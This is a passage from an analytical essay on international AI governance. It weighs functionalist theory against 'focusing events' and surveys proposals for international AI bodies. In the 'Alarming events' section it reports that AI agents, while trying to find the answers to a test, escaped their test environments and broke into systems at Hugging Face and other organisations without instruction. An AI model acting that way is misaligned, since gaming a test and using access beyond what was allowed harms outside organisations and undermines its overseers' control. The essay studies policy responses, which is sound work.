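However, neither the timing nor the aims of these protests fit postfunctionalism. The United States had dropped out of the network's joint tests in 2025 and withdrawn its support from the Report by February 2026, months before the protests. The protesters were worried about electricity bills, water and the power of AI companies, not about foreign evaluators, and members of Congress responded with proposals for more oversight. Public anger has so far created demand for authority, as the early neofunctionalists hoped, but at the national level rather than the international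 one.

A defender of the theory could reply that identity acted earlier and less directly, through the election of a president who distrusts international bodies, even if voters had never heard of the network. This is a persuasive explanation of why the United States voted against the UN panel's members and refused to back the Report, since it had no military secret to protect in either case. It is a less persuasive explanation of US policy on testing, because the same administration kept its seat in the network and continued to write guidance.

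### Alarming events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Such an event can move a neglected proposal to the top of the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland found that the event is seldom enough by itself. Earthquakes affected American policy more than hurricanes did, partly because an organised community of experts was ready to use them.

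Two events in 2026 caused particular alarm. In April, Claude Mythos Preview showed that a model could complete a long simulated attack on a computer network. The first news of AI agents escaping from their test environments came in July. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion, and days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. The models had been trying to find the answers to a test, and nobody had told them to break in. Anthropic then searched its records and found that several of its models had entered three organisations' systems, in cases going back to April. The damage appears to have been limited.

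Many policy steps followed, but several had other causes.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Connection with the alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on early government access to models | Probable: the order concerns the abilities that made Mythos alarming |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Direct: officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards |
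| July | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act | Uncertain: its sponsors also wanted uniform national rules |
| Weeks after 16 July | Two representatives propose an AI Kill Switch Act, requiring developers to be able to shut a model down | Direct: the incidents prompted the bill |
| 2 August | The EU's AI Office gains its enforcement powers | None: legislators had fixed the date in 2024 |
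| 3–4 August | News of the completed White House testing framework; officials brief companies | Mostly April: the June order had set a 60-day deadline |
| 7 August | OpenAI says Astra may have "critical" cyber abilities and later confirms a slower release | Partial: it was also tightening security after the incidents |
| October | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Direct: the questions are about the breaches |
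| By early December | Members of Congress publish the draft SAFE AI Act | Partial: sponsors cite the incidents among other reasons |

Some evidence besides the dates links Mythos to the June order. The American Conservative reported that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had alarmed officials and helped drive the order. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* attributes the Kill Switch Act to the July events. But the White House framework, which came less than three weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, would have been due then even if no agent had left its test environment.

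With these corrections, the shock account still explains the timing of national policy better than functionalism does. The US centre had run cyber tests for nearly two years without early access becoming formal policy, but the president acted within about two months of Mythos. OpenAI postponed Astra during a security crisis of its own, and no institute's finding is known to have had such an effect.

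Technical work still mattered, because the British institute's evaluation gave ministers an independent measure of what Mythos could do. This made the alarm harder to dismiss as marketing. The institutes may be the kind of expert community that Birkland thought a focusing event needs. Fear created the demand, but a functionalist could accept that technical work played this role.

The account gives little indication of who gains the authority. After the April and June alarms, the White House and the security agencies gained most, and foreigners lost access. An accident can also strengthen an international body, as it did after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986. Five months later, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. The agency had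 existed since 1957, so governments already had a place to negotiate and a staff to take on the new tasks.

Nearly five months after Hugging Face's disclosure, governments have produced the Paris Call and a UN appeal for a framework, but no treaty on reporting AI incidents. The AI incidents did far less harm than Chernobyl, which spread radiation across many borders. Governments also had no body like the atomic agency, since the network has no mandate to receive incident reports.

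### Designs for going further, or for staying plural

Proposals for such a body are older than the institutes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four such bodies a few months before Bletchley. The group included Yoshua Bengio and staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *The potential functions of an international institution for AI safety* (Leone De Castris and Thomas, 2024) examined which functions of the British and American institutes an international one could perform. It treated the functions as separate modules and did not require a new organisation, which brings it close to Mitrany's position.

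Others prefer to keep AI governance spread across many institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings commentary (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), calls attempts to consolidate AI governance premature and proposes a "network of networks" modelled on the internet.

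| Design | Purpose | Step from the present bodies that it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | Build expert consensus on benefits and risks | Governments support one scientific body and keep their interests out of its findings |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (same) | Set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance | States turn voluntary guidance into commitments that outsiders can check |
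| Frontier AI Collaborative (same) | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Developers and their governments share technology that they now guard |
| AI Safety Project (same) | Carry out large-scale joint research, like the physics laboratory CERN | Developers open their models to a common body, beyond the evaluators they choose |
| International AI safety institute (Leone De Castris and Thomas) | Research, evaluations and support for policymakers | National institutes hand some of their work to a shared one |
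| Regime complex (Carnegie Endowment) | Divide the work among overlapping bodies | No transfer of authority, but agreement on common principles |
| Network of networks (Kerry and colleagues) | Adapt quickly through many forums | No transfer of authority, but wider participation, especially by poorer countries |

The commission is the closest to being realised, because the Report and the UN panel already perform most of its functions. Ho and colleagues warned that politicisation could prevent it from building consensus, and the American withdrawal from the Report has borne out that warning. The research project and the collaborative are much further off. Ho and colleagues foresaw that developers would hesitate to give a common project deep access to their models, since its staff might copy one, and in June 2026 the US government was restricting foreign access altogether.

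The governance organisation would need a way to make states comply. Ho and colleagues suggested using the approach from aviation, where states can prohibit flights from countries that lack certification under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization. States might likewise refuse AI products from uncertified countries. This could work on a small exporter that wants foreign customers, but few governments seem likely to refuse American models, on which their companies increasingly depend.

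The 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* outlines a more gradual route through standard-setting. The institutes could work on one track with the governments that signed at Seoul, on another with the United States and China, and on a third open to every country. The tracks could run in parallel, and the institutes would keep them consistent. The plan depends on national institutes being free to cooperate with rival countries as well as friendly ones, which the American centre's present mandate makes unlikely.

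The plural designs require less and describe the present more accurately. Carnegie's regime complex is close to Schmitter's "spill-around", but Carnegie sees advantages in it because governments can choose partners to suit the problem and start without a treaty. Carnegie also warns that nobody coordinates the whole, and that dissatisfied states can go "forum shopping" or set up rival bodies. China's new organisation in Shanghai may turn out to be a rival body of this kind.

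Kerry and colleagues argue that a distributed system is resilient because information can take another path when one fails. This holds for methods and published research, which any institute can pass on, but not for access to an unreleased model, which often has a single source. When American companies withheld new models from the British institute in September, nine other members of the network could not supply them.

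### Is three years long enough?

Functionalists can object that all these comparisons come too early. Central bankers formed the Basle Committee at the end of 1974, after a German bank's failure disrupted foreign exchange markets, and took until 1988 to agree on capital requirements. The literature review *International AI Institutions* cites a scholar's point that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. Three years after Bletchley, the AI bodies would be well ahead of both precedents.

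The objection is a sound defence of the theory, but it gives less support to the hope that the process will produce an authority in time to be useful. At the rate the UN panel reported, the length of software task that leading systems can complete would double five to nine times in three years, making it at least 30 times as long. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that international standard-setting is slow, while a frontier model is outdated and widely available a year later. They suggested that small groups of leading states might have to deal with urgent risks first.

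Lack of time also explains only part of the record, because governments can move quickly when they want to. American agencies wrote a national testing framework in about two months, while the network's members took 20 months from their first meeting to complete voluntary guidance on the simplest kind of test. Lack of time cannot explain steps backwards, such as the American absence from joint tests, although a later government could reverse them.

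Some people in the industry would rather slow the technology than wait for institutions to catch up. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about the risk that AI systems will soon develop their successors without human involvement. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing such work, since no company or country can safely slow down unless it can verify that its rivals are doing the same.

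Mitrany's sequence begins with shared technical needs like this kind of verification. But inspectors would have to examine the most closely guarded research of the companies and countries that compete hardest. So although verification could give international bodies more time, it would be one of the most difficult tasks to separate from national power.
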